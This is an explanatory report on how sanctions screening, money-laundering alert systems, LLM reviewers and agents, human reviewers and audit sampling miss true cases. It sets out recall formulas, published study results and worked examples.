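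In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) measured how often screening misses respelled names, using Turkish spellings. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Huyut compared a standard fuzzy matcher, set to a threshold of 85, with a version that also used embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.

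| How the listed person's name appeared | Recall, fuzzy matching | Recall, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The fuzzy matcher's overall recall was 93.1%, but that figure depends on the mix of names in the test, and a bank's own recall will depend on its customers. Huyut generated the spellings by rule, so real ones may be easier or harder to match. Even so, recall differs widely between the rows. A bank that tests its filter only with exact names could measure 100% recall while missing nearly a third of the listed people in the hardest group.

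Language models can also have trouble with names in non-Latin scripts. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether two names belonged to the same person, changing only the script of the names. The true pairs matched a person's usual name with an alias, birth name or pseudonym, which is harder to recognise than a respelling. When the questions were in Marathi, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi.

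Much of this loss came from a badly placed threshold. In Devanagari, true pairs still tended to score higher than false ones, but almost all the true pairs fell below the threshold. In a test on 120 true and 120 false pairs, Gopal and colleagues added the same constant to every score. This raised the share of true pairs the model recognised from 5.8% to 80.8%, while the share of false pairs it accepted rose only from 0.8% to 5%. A single threshold for all scripts can produce far more misses in one script than in another, so a bank needs to measure recall separately for each script.

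### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models can tell a respelling from a different name better than fuzzy methods can. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and compared each with four other strings. Their own fictitious example shows the four types:

| Case type | Compared with "ABC International Ltd." |
|---|---|
| Clear match | ABC International Ltd. |
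| Close match | ABC Int'l Limited |
| Close non-match | A&C International LLC |
| Clear non-match | Main Street Bank |

This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model. The eight models were one larger and one smaller model from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova). Allen and Hatfield gave the models a few examples in the prompt, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and then averaged the results over thresholds between 80 and 95.

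On uncleaned text, the language models found 40% more true matches than the average of four standard fuzzy methods. Cleaning the text first with 54 replacement rules for common abbreviations reduced this advantage to about 17%, so much of it came from variations that simple rules could handle. The advantage over the best fuzzy method, a "weighted ratio" that chooses among several algorithms, was 11%. These are relative gains, so if the fuzzy method caught 80 of 100 true matches, a language model would catch about 89.

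Compared with weighted-ratio fuzzy matching on cleaned text, the larger language models raised 92% fewer false alarms and the smaller ones 80% fewer. The fuzzy methods gave close matches and close non-matches similar scores, while the language models scored most matches above 90 and most non-matches below 10.

These extreme scores make the choice of threshold less important, but they also make misses harder to find. A fuzzy method that misses a true match may score it just below the threshold, where below-the-line testing can find it. A language model that wrongly rejects a match may score it 5 out of 100, alongside the obvious non-matches.

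The test was easier than real screening in several ways. GPT-4o, which was not one of the models tested, wrote the close matches and non-matches, and its variations may be easy for other language models to classify. The names and addresses came from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, including the US, France and Germany, while the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because they have many transliterations, but transliterations caused the most misses in Huyut's test.

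They also compared ready-made pairs, half of them true matches. A bank has to search a whole list, and nearly all of its comparisons are clear non-matches, so the 92% figure cannot be used to predict how far the bank's alerts would fall.

### How a cascade can lose a true match

The language models' main drawback was that they were slow. The larger ones took an average of three minutes to make 400 comparisons that took the fuzzy methods about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to a language model. It counts identical strings as a match. For other pairs, it calculates the weighted ratio, rejects anything below 45, accepts anything above 98 and sends the rest to the language model.

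The cascade cut the larger models' average running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. But Allen and Hatfield chose the limits of 45 and 98 using their test data, then measured accuracy on the same data. New data could contain true matches that score below 45, and the cascade would reject them before they reached the language model. A cascade with the same lower limit that used plain edit distance on uncleaned text would have rejected "SIS DOO", which scored 40%, even if a language model could have recognised the company.

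If the first stage only rejects pairs and passes on everything else, then

Recall of the cascade = recall of the first stage × share of the remaining true matches that the second stage catches.

In Huyut's experiment, a fuzzy matcher raised alerts and three language models each reviewed them. The matcher flagged 93.1% of the 1,200 listed people and missed 83. The best model escalated about 98.4% of the flagged people, so the two together caught about 92% of everyone listed. Even a perfect language model could not have raised that total above 93.1%. Each language model missed only 17 to 24 of the people the matcher had flagged, so a bank that tests only its language model would overlook most of the misses in such a system.

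### Language models as reviewers

The policy in Huyut's test allowed a model to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, such as a different name or a date of birth that conflicted with every listed date. A different spelling of the name or a small date discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, was not enough. For comparison, Huyut used a simple program that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

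The simple program sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 screened to the next level of review, and the three language models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the models also cleared some listed people. All three met the safety criterion Huyut had set before the experiment, which allowed a model's miss rate to exceed the simple program's by at most two percentage points, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

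Huyut then found an error in the test data. The program that generated the customers had given 21 listed people dates of birth that truly conflicted with the list. The simple program followed the policy when it cleared them, but the test wrongly counted them as misses. This error had made the language models look as safe as the simple program they might replace. Without those 21 people, the simple program missed nobody whom the matcher had flagged, while the language models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none of them met the safety criterion.

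These few misses had a different main cause in each model. DeepSeek's model wrongly reported a date conflict in 18 of its 21 misses, and Google's Gemma wrongly classed the names as different in 11 of its 17. Alibaba's Qwen rated the name and date as compatible in 17 of its 24 misses but still cleared the alert. Software can catch that contradiction by comparing the model's assessment with its decision. Huyut suggests using ordinary code to compare dates and the language model to compare names, but did not test this combination.

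Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off with data from OpenSanctions, whose analysts had labelled pairs of records as the same or different. The rule-based matcher OpenSanctions had used in its own work reached a recall of 99.4% and a precision of 84.5%. GPT-4o had slightly lower recall, 99.1%, but a precision of 98.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had still higher precision, but its recall was only about 92%. Smith and colleagues ranked the systems mainly by F1, which weights precision and recall equally, so GPT-4o scores well above the rules even though it misses slightly more true matches.

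True matches that the index missed do not lower any of these recall figures, because the analysts labelled only pairs that the index had returned.

OpenSanctions now uses two language models to decide whether records from different lists describe the same person. This is part of maintaining the list rather than screening customers. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* explains that one model acts as an analyst and proposes a decision, while the other acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person reviews the records.

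In one case, the first model marked two records of a Chinese politician for merging because the name, birth month and ethnicity agreed. The second model flagged that one record listed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's, and the pair went to manual review. In another case, two Austrian records had a similarity score of 0.97, but the models did not merge them because one concerned the village of Schlins and the other the village of Schruns.

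The models can also be wrong. OpenSanctions reports that they have had trouble accounting for the possibility that a defence minister might later become prime minister. If both models make the same mistake, the pair of records does not go to manual review. Wrongly keeping one person's two records apart could then affect screening, because a spelling known from one list would be missing from the other record.

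### Companies that are not on the list

Name matching also cannot catch a company that is under sanctions only because of its owner. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how well company names indicate ownership, using US government contractors that had declared their parent companies. In nearly a quarter of the true parent-subsidiary pairs, the two names had no distinctive word in common, as with HEICO Corp and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace LLC.

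The best of five matching methods found 4.2% of these pairs. Most were never compared, because seven methods of choosing candidates, even combined, proposed only 6.8% of them. The pairs came from ordinary contractors that had reported their owners to the government, whereas a person under sanctions has a reason to hide the connection.

A screening system needs ownership data as well as names, and that data can be out of date. In 2022, Apple's Irish subsidiary made two payments, worth £635,619 together, to Okko, a Russian streaming service with an app in the App Store. Okko had belonged to the Russian bank Sberbank. The UK sanctioned Sberbank in April, and the bank sold Okko to JSC New Opportunities in May. On 29 June, the UK sanctioned New Opportunities too, which made it illegal to pay Okko. Apple's subsidiary made the first payment the next day and the second four weeks later.

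OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) found that the subsidiary, Apple Distribution International, had relied mainly on developers' own declarations and data from outside providers. The providers' tools did not detect the sale in time, although several news articles had reported it. OFSI fined the subsidiary £390,000 but accepted that it had not known or had reason to suspect that the payments were illegal. The subsidiary discovered who owned Okko only after commissioning an outside report, prompted by a third party's concerns about Okko that were unrelated to UK sanctions.

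## Money-laundering alerts: learned scores, AI investigators and human review

Unlike sanctions screening, transaction monitoring has no published list of names to check against, so it has to identify money launderers by their behaviour, which they try to make look ordinary. Some banks now do this in layers. Fixed rules raise alerts, a machine-learning model scores customers or ranks the alerts, and in newer designs a language model gathers evidence on each alert and proposes closing or escalating it. A person usually makes the final decision. Any layer can miss a launderer, and later layers seldom correct the mistake because they receive only what the earlier ones passed on.

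### Rules and thresholds

A rule generates alerts from payment records and misses any launderer who stays below its threshold. Because rules usually test one feature at a time, a customer who is slightly unusual in five ways may trigger none of them.

Banks keep their thresholds confidential, but *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) points out that bank employees have sometimes helped criminals launder money, so the thresholds could leak. To detect a leak, it proposes that the bank estimate how transaction amounts would be distributed if launderers did not know the threshold, then compare that estimate with the actual distribution. An unexpected cluster just below the threshold suggests that someone knows it.

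Rules also raise many false alarms. Östman and colleagues cite industry reports that put the share of false alarms at 90% to 98%. Banks therefore often use a model to filter the alerts. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (Tariq, Kaja and Hassani, 2026) describes a system designed to filter payments that a bank's rules have already flagged. One version repeatedly keeps the more unusual half of the accounts and discards the rest, so it never re-examines an account discarded in the first round.

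### Learned scores and limited capacity

A scoring model can instead replace the rules and give every customer a single score based on many measurements of their activity. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on. The model combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that a customer is a mule. It uses 280 features, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing money over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days.

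OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The bank raises alerts on cases that score at least 0.8. A money mule who scores 0.75 gets no immediate review, and neither does one who scores 0.85 in a week when the analysts have no time left.

This capacity limit puts a ceiling on recall. If analysts can review k accounts and there are n true cases, then

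Recall ≤ k / n.

*TRACK*, a paper by Lim, Tae and colleagues for a conference in February 2027, shows this effect in tests. Many models reduce an account's transactions to totals and averages before learning from them, so a couple of illicit transfers among hundreds of ordinary ones barely change the result. TRACK processes each transaction separately and keeps the strongest signals. The table shows the share of suspicious accounts it found with 1,000 alerts and the share a perfect ranking would have found.

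| Dataset | Suspicious accounts in the test | Perfect ranking | TRACK | Best competing account-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld (synthetic) | 1,643 | 61% | 38% | 23% |
| AMLNet (synthetic) | 247 | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| AMLSim (synthetic) | 423 | 100% | 99.9% | 85% |
| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin) | 1,747 | 57% | 27% | 23% |
| HOFINET (real interbank network) | 2,723 | 37% | 27% | 28% |

TRACK's advantage disappears on HOFINET, the only dataset from a real interbank network. With 100 alerts, both TRACK and its best competitor found 3.5% of HOFINET's suspicious accounts, and a perfect ranking would have found 3.7%. Nearly every alert was correct, but more than 96% of the suspicious accounts went unreviewed. A better model could hardly have found more with 100 alerts, but more analysts could have reviewed more alerts.

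The labels in these datasets are also cruder than those from a bank's own cases. An account counts as suspicious if it sent or received at least one flagged transaction, so an innocent business that a launderer paid would count as a true case. Lim and colleagues say that no investigator has judged the accounts.

### Learning from past alerts

Most scoring models learn from labelled examples, which banks draw largely from their own past work. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurers, notes that researchers typically train models to predict suspicious activity reports rather than confirmed crime. The labels rarely improve because banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022).

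Customers who never triggered an alert often count as innocent, so a model can score well while missing the same launderers the old system missed. Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers among its customers. Half of them deposit cash and half disguise the money as payment for goods. The old rules cover only cash and have caught 400 of the 500 cash launderers, so the bank has labeled the other 600 launderers innocent. The bank then tests two models, and neither flags any customer who is truly innocent.

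| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled launderers caught | 380 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Unlabelled launderers caught | 0 of 600 | 200 of 600 |
| Recall the bank measures | 95% | 90% |
| Precision the bank measures | 100% | 64% |
| True recall | 38% | 56% |

Model B catches far more launderers, but the bank counts 200 of its correct alerts as false alarms and chooses Model A.

OCBC's labels are better than most because they come from police orders to seize money as well as from the bank's analysts. Victims of fraud often go to the police, so the bank learns about some mules that its own system missed. The two sources gave 1,680 mules and 496 customers whom analysts had cleared. The bank then added customers without labels as innocent examples until there were five innocent customers for every mule. More than nine in ten of the "innocent" customers were therefore people nobody had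 investigated.

A few undetected mules scattered at random among them would probably do little harm. They are more of a problem if they behave alike, because the model then learns to treat their behaviour as innocent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that undetected mules distort this part of the data. Some of the model's features also depend on earlier suspicion, such as the value of a customer's transactions with people the bank has already reported. These features should help the model find associates of known mules, but they help little with a network that nobody has reported.

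A bank can try to avoid the problem by looking for unusual behaviour without using labels. Tariq and colleagues do this because they consider labels so scarce and subjective that learning from them is "almost infeasible". But this works only if launderers stand out. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) reports that it failed because the illicit transactions sat within clusters of normal ones. In the same study, a model trained on labels for about 5% of the data matched one trained on all the labels, with software picking the most useful cases to label next. The researchers could look up each label in an existing dataset, but a bank has to investigate each case and may still get the answer wrong.

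### Simulating bad labels

Östman and colleagues built their software, AMLGENTEX, partly to study how such labels affect detection. It generates an artificial payment network in which the true launderers are known, and can then damage the labels in several ways:

- It can remove labels, with the user choosing what fraction to keep.
- It can switch the labels of random accounts, so that some launderers count as innocent and some innocent customers as launderers.
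- It can mislabel accounts that take part in a particular laundering pattern.
- It can label innocent accounts as suspicious because they dealt with a launderer.

The researchers tested several models for 16 weeks of simulated activity at 12 banks, covering 100,000 accounts, of which only 1,850 laundered money. The models performed worse with fewer labels. Two graph neural networks, which learn from an account's neighbours as well as the account itself, performed best and gained the most from extra labels. Even with data pooled from all 12 banks and 60% of the labels, average precision was only about 15% at settings that caught more than 60% of the launderers, so most alerts would have been false.

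In another experiment, the simulated launderers changed their methods halfway through. The models got worse as the test period moved further from the training period, improved briefly, then got worse again. The brief improvement came because the new schemes began by gathering and spreading money in the same way as the old ones. A model can therefore appear effective against a new scheme when it detects only the early steps.

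Östman and colleagues report experiments with missing labels but not wrong ones, although the software can simulate both. A bank's data usually labels an undetected launderer as legitimate rather than leaving the account unlabelled. Mislabelling a whole laundering pattern would come closest to simulating a type of laundering that a bank fails to detect.

### Why measured recall differs from a bank's recall

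Two studies of LightGBM models show how much recall depends on which cases are counted. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) tested a model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which about 0.1% were laundering. With the threshold set for about 90% precision, the model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. There were roughly 1,400 true cases, so recall was under 5%.

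OCBC's model had almost the same precision, 91%, but a recall of 82%. One reason for the gap in recall is that the tasks were different, since OCBC's model scored customers using real data. Another is that OCBC could count only the mules among cases that someone had reviewed, while the synthetic data had a label for every transaction, including those the model didn't flag.

Nobody knows what percentage of the people OCBC scores are mules, so its recall among them could be much lower than 82%. In live use, analysts confirmed as mules 89 of every 100 cases they reviewed each week. If the model scored 25,000 cases, those 89 would be 71% of all the mules if 0.5% of the cases were mules, but only 18% if 2% were.

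Every launderer in a synthetic dataset is known, but they follow patterns that programmers already knew about. The data therefore cannot be used to estimate how many real launderers use other methods. Nahimana and Gaba warn against treating results on synthetic data, including their own, as estimates of performance in production.

### What OCBC gained

Few banks have published results from live use. OCBC compared its model with the five rule-based reports it had used before. Over one month of live use, the share of alerts that analysts confirmed as mules was 89%, against 61% under the rules, and the number of alerts per month was 302, against 211. That works out at about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129. (The paper itself puts the gain at 60% beyond existing review workflows, which does not follow directly from these figures.)

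This is good evidence that the rules had missed a lot of mules, because the new model found many more with the same kind of review. But it gives no estimate of how many mules both systems missed. The comparison also relies on the decisions of analysts, who could see the model's reasons when they confirmed its alerts.

A language model wrote those reasons by turning the ten most influential features into a short explanation. Evaluators tested three language models on 20 alerts about confirmed mules. The one OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness, so its explanations often left out signals an analyst would expect. Every test case was a real mule, so the test could not show whether the explanations would help an analyst recognise a false alarm.

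### AI investigators

Besides explaining a score, a language-model agent can look up records, decide what to look up next and recommend what to do with the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) presents a system that receives the alert, the transactions behind it, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and notes on earlier cases. It recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case, and must cite evidence for its reasons. It also checks whether its recommendation changes sensibly when a key fact changes, for example when a payment to a high-risk company is removed.

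On synthetic data, 98% of the system's citations were valid, but its F1 score for escalation was only 0.62. Depending on the precision, recall could be anywhere from 45% to 100%, so the system may have missed more than half of the cases it should have escalated. Valid citations do little to prevent this, because an agent can cite five genuine records and still overlook a sixth that would have changed the decision.

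An agent can miss evidence by never retrieving it, or by retrieving it and leaving it out of its findings. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on public cryptocurrency records. It used 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers. Earlier researchers had marked which transfers were part of the laundering. The agent started with a few known transfers, searched the records for up to 50 rounds and submitted a list of the transfers it considered relevant.

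With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent's average precision across the 24 cases was 81% and its average recall was 60%. But these averages give a theft with 30 laundering transfers the same weight as one with 400,000. Across all 24 cases, the agent found about 12,000 of the 691,539 laundering transfers, or less than 2%.

For each case,

Recall = share of true transfers retrieved × share of those that the agent submitted.

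| Case | Laundering transfers | Retrieved | Submitted, of those retrieved | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 57% | 0.4% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 45% | 1.0% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the Upbit and Bybit cases, the agent stopped before exploring most of the trail. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 laundering transfers but submitted a list of six, only one of which was correct.

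Fu and colleagues also ran four models three times each on three small cases: Cashio, Uranium Finance and SpankChain. In these 36 runs, 97.63% of the missed transfers appeared in the agents' tool results but not in their final answers. The omissions were less serious than this percentage suggests, because about 70% of the misses came from Cashio, where every omitted transfer either had a value of zero or took place before the first known transfer. All 12 Cashio runs found every later transfer that moved money. The percentage is also a poor guide to large cases such as Upbit, where the agent missed most transfers because it never looked at them.

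Checking the agent's answers for errors would not reveal these omissions. In the Upbit case, 85% of the transfers it submitted were correct, but more than 99% of the true transfers were missing from its list. In repeated runs on Bybit, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had similar precision (92% and 93%), but Astra submitted roughly ten times as many of the true transfers.

Tracing stolen cryptocurrency is different from reviewing bank alerts. The agent in AMLBench started from a known crime and could see every transfer on the blockchain. A bank's agent has to decide whether there was a crime, and it can't follow the money after a transfer to another bank. But most bank alerts involve far fewer transactions than the Upbit theft.

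### How reviewers defer to software

Reviewers wrongly close some alerts, so human review has its own recall. Software can lower that recall through automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook problems the machine did not flag. Accepting a wrong proposal to close an alert is an error of commission.

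Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. In an experiment described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and omissions that researchers had planted.

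In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were also less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Disagreeing takes extra work in alert review too, because a reviewer can agree to close an alert with one click but has to start an investigation to keep it open.

Trained reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than these results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI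 advice less often than the general public, but were no more willing to follow correct advice. So training that makes reviewers sceptical of software may not make them any less likely to reject a correct warning.

### How people miss rare cases

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which participants searched images for a target. Their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

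*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people's ability to tell them from other items changes little, but people demand more evidence before they answer "yes". For an alert reviewer, this would mean closing a doubtful case that would have seemed suspicious in a queue with more real launderers.

It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to alert review. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which it appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Alert reviewers seldom get such feedback. But in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looking for cancerous blood cells got no feedback during the main task and still missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells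 when only 10% of the images showed one. They knew in advance how rare these cells were, just as alert reviewers know that most alerts are false.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help. If each person is right about a cancerous cell with probability p, the majority of three independent people is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 48.9%, this gives 48.4%, slightly worse than one person alone. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern when they took the majority of seven answers. When the typical reviewer is wrong more often than right, a majority vote makes the result worse, and a model trained on those votes learns the same mistakes.

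In a later experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed practice images with feedback into participants' real work. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the practice images from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the real work, where the share stayed at 20%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, similar practice, using short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms.

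When true cases are common, people instead say "yes" too readily. At OCBC, 89% of the new alerts were confirmed as mules, so its analysts may have come to expect guilt. This could have inflated the figure, although nobody has tested it.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many true cases money-laundering reviewers miss. OCBC's analysts said the written explanations made alerts easier to assess, and that they could judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. That saves time, but an incomplete explanation could influence whether they start one.

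### Does a human in the loop make automatic closure safe?

When a bank lets software close alerts but leaves the important decisions to people, the protection against missed cases depends on which alerts those people see.

Of the invented bank's 20,000 alerts, 1,000 concern real launderers. Suppose an agent recommends closing 15,000 alerts, including 50 on real launderers, and passes on the other 5,000. If the software closes the 15,000 automatically, reviewers never see those 50 alerts. However careful they are, they can only remove false alarms from the remaining 5,000 or add mistakes of their own.

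The bank could instead have human reviewers approve every closure. They would be looking for 50 launderers among 15,000 alerts, or one in 300, and each alert would come with a recommendation to close it. If reviewers missed 30% of the launderers, as in the original experiment on rare targets, they would find 35 of the 50. If they caught only a quarter, as in the least favourable result for the doctors, they would find 12 or 13. At half an hour per alert, a proper review would take 7,500 hours, which would use up most of the time saved. Reviewers under pressure would probably spend a few seconds on each.

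Automatic closure could still be better than the process it replaces. Suppose that reviewers working without the agent miss 20% of the 1,000 launderers in the full queue, or 200. With the agent, they review a shorter queue with a higher share of true cases and miss 10% of the remaining 950, or 95. Adding the 50 that the agent closed, the bank misses 145 launderers instead of 200. These percentages are invented, and slightly different ones could reverse the result. A bank therefore needs to measure the miss rates of both its software and its reviewers, because it cannot infer either rate from the fact that a person is involved.

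A second language model would be a cheaper check, but it may also overlook omissions, the weakness that matters most here. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing what the notes left out. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including repeated votes and different instructions, but none made the models reliable at detecting omissions in a single note.

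Reviewers may be more effective if they also review some cases the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI system flagged only 60% of the detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met their payment-error targets by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 25. The combined approach was more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors, because flagged cases received no second review.

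A bank can similarly check a sample of its automatically closed alerts. Investigators should reach their own decision before they see the software's recommendation, because seeing it first could expose the check to the same automation bias it is meant to detect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI advice.

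## Audit: from samples to testing every entry

Auditors have long relied on samples like the one a bank might take of its closed alerts. A large company can record millions of ledger entries a year, too many for anyone to check the documents behind each one, so auditors check a small share and draw a conclusion about the rest. Software can now score every entry, but people still check the documents for only a few. If the software picks those few and auditors find no errors in them, they can conclude much less about the others.

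### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

If one invoice in twenty is false, an auditor who opens 50 at random has about an 8% chance of picking no false ones. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample misleads the auditor in this way. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as opening a forged invoice and accepting it as genuine. A bigger sample reduces sampling risk but doesn't help if a forgery is good enough to fool the auditor every time.

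The PCAOB's standards allow auditors to test every item, pick specific items for a reason such as size, or draw a sample they expect to represent the whole (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, 2024). Picking specific items is often the best way to find errors, but only a representative sample lets the auditor calculate anything about the untested items.

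### How many clean entries are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the entries in a large ledger are wrong. An entry drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so n random entries are all correct with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor wants this probability to be no higher than β, the risk of wrongly accepting a ledger with that many errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to β and taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest sample that can support a conclusion when it contains no errors:

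n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For p, the auditor uses the tolerable error rate, which is the highest acceptable rate. With a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the ledger, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 entries. If all 59 are correct, the auditor can conclude that the error rate is below 5%, because a ledger with a 5% error rate would pass this test no more than one time in twenty.

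The size of the ledger does not appear in the formula. A sample of 59 supports the same conclusion about ten thousand entries as about ten million. What makes a sample expensive is a low tolerable rate:

| Tolerable error rate | Clean entries needed at 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one of the 59 entries is wrong, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate is below about 7.8%. The auditor would have had to plan a sample of 93 to allow for one error and still support the 5% limit.

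The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample, but reviewers miss some. If the auditor recognised only 70% of errors, the chance of finding one in a random entry would fall from 5% to 3.5%. A sample of 59 entries with no errors found would then carry a 12% risk of wrongly accepting the ledger, and the auditor would need 85 entries to bring the risk back to 5%.

### Errors in dollars and rare frauds

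A 5% error rate could mean thousands of trivial mistakes or a few enormous ones. Auditors who care about the total dollar amount of errors can sample dollars instead of entries, which is called monetary-unit sampling. Each recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $1 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one.

Suppose a company records $200 million of unpaid customer invoices. The auditor picks 59 of those dollars at random, checks the invoice each belongs to and finds them all correct. At the same 5% risk, the auditor can conclude that the company has overstated the total by less than 5%, or $10 million. The method is much weaker against understatement because the auditor picks only from recorded dollars. The auditor is unlikely to pick a debt that the company recorded at $1,000 instead of $1 million, and cannot pick one that the company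 left out.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare frauds. If ten entries in a million are fraudulent, a sample of 59 has about one chance in 1,700 of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to check about a quarter of the entries. Software that examines every entry is attractive because it might find those ten directly.

### Two meanings of testing everything

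Some software can fully test every item, for example by comparing the quantity on each invoice with the quantity on the matching shipping record. This removes sampling risk. Non-sampling risk remains, because an employee who invents a sale may also invent a shipping record that matches it. The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group raised a related concern, that auditors using such analysis might rely too much on information the company itself produced.

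Other software only ranks the entries. A machine-learning model might give a high score to an entry posted at midnight, or one linking two accounts the company rarely uses together. The auditor then opens the entries with the highest scores. KPMG's transaction-scoring tool scans millions of entries for anomalies, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025).

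Ranking entries can work much better than selecting them at random. Suppose a ledger of 1,000,000 entries contains 100 misstatements and the auditor has time to open 500 entries. A random 500 has only about a 5% chance of including even one misstatement. If the model ranks 60 of the misstatements in its top 500, the auditor finds all 60, provided they are recognisable once opened.

The other 40 misstatements are among the 999,500 entries nobody opened, possibly because they look ordinary. A sales manager who invents revenue can use typical amounts, regular customers and normal working hours. The model may rank these entries low, and it will do so again next year if the manager repeats the method, whereas a random sample would leave them out only by chance.

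Suppose the auditor opens the top 500 entries and finds nothing wrong. If those entries had been chosen at random, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.6%. That calculation does not apply to the 500 highest-ranked entries, because it requires every entry to have had the same chance of selection, and lower-ranked entries had none. The auditor therefore cannot tell from this result whether the remaining entries contain no misstatements or 50,000.

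An auditor could reply that finding no errors in the highest-ranked entries is better evidence than a clean random sample, because those entries are the most likely to be wrong. This is correct if the error rate in the top 500 is at least as high as in the whole ledger. That assumption is reasonable for typing mistakes and duplicate payments, which often look odd. It is least safe for frauds by people who know what the software flags, and the auditor can't test the assumption by opening only the top entries.

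### Restoring the bound with a random sample

The auditor can restore a guarantee by also drawing a random sample from the entries that the model ranked too low for anyone to open. If m of these are all correct, the error rate among the unopened entries is below

1 − β^(1/m).

This is the earlier formula solved for p. It holds however poorly the model ranks entries, but only if the auditor selects the sample at random. Picking a few low-ranked entries that look interesting does not give this bound.

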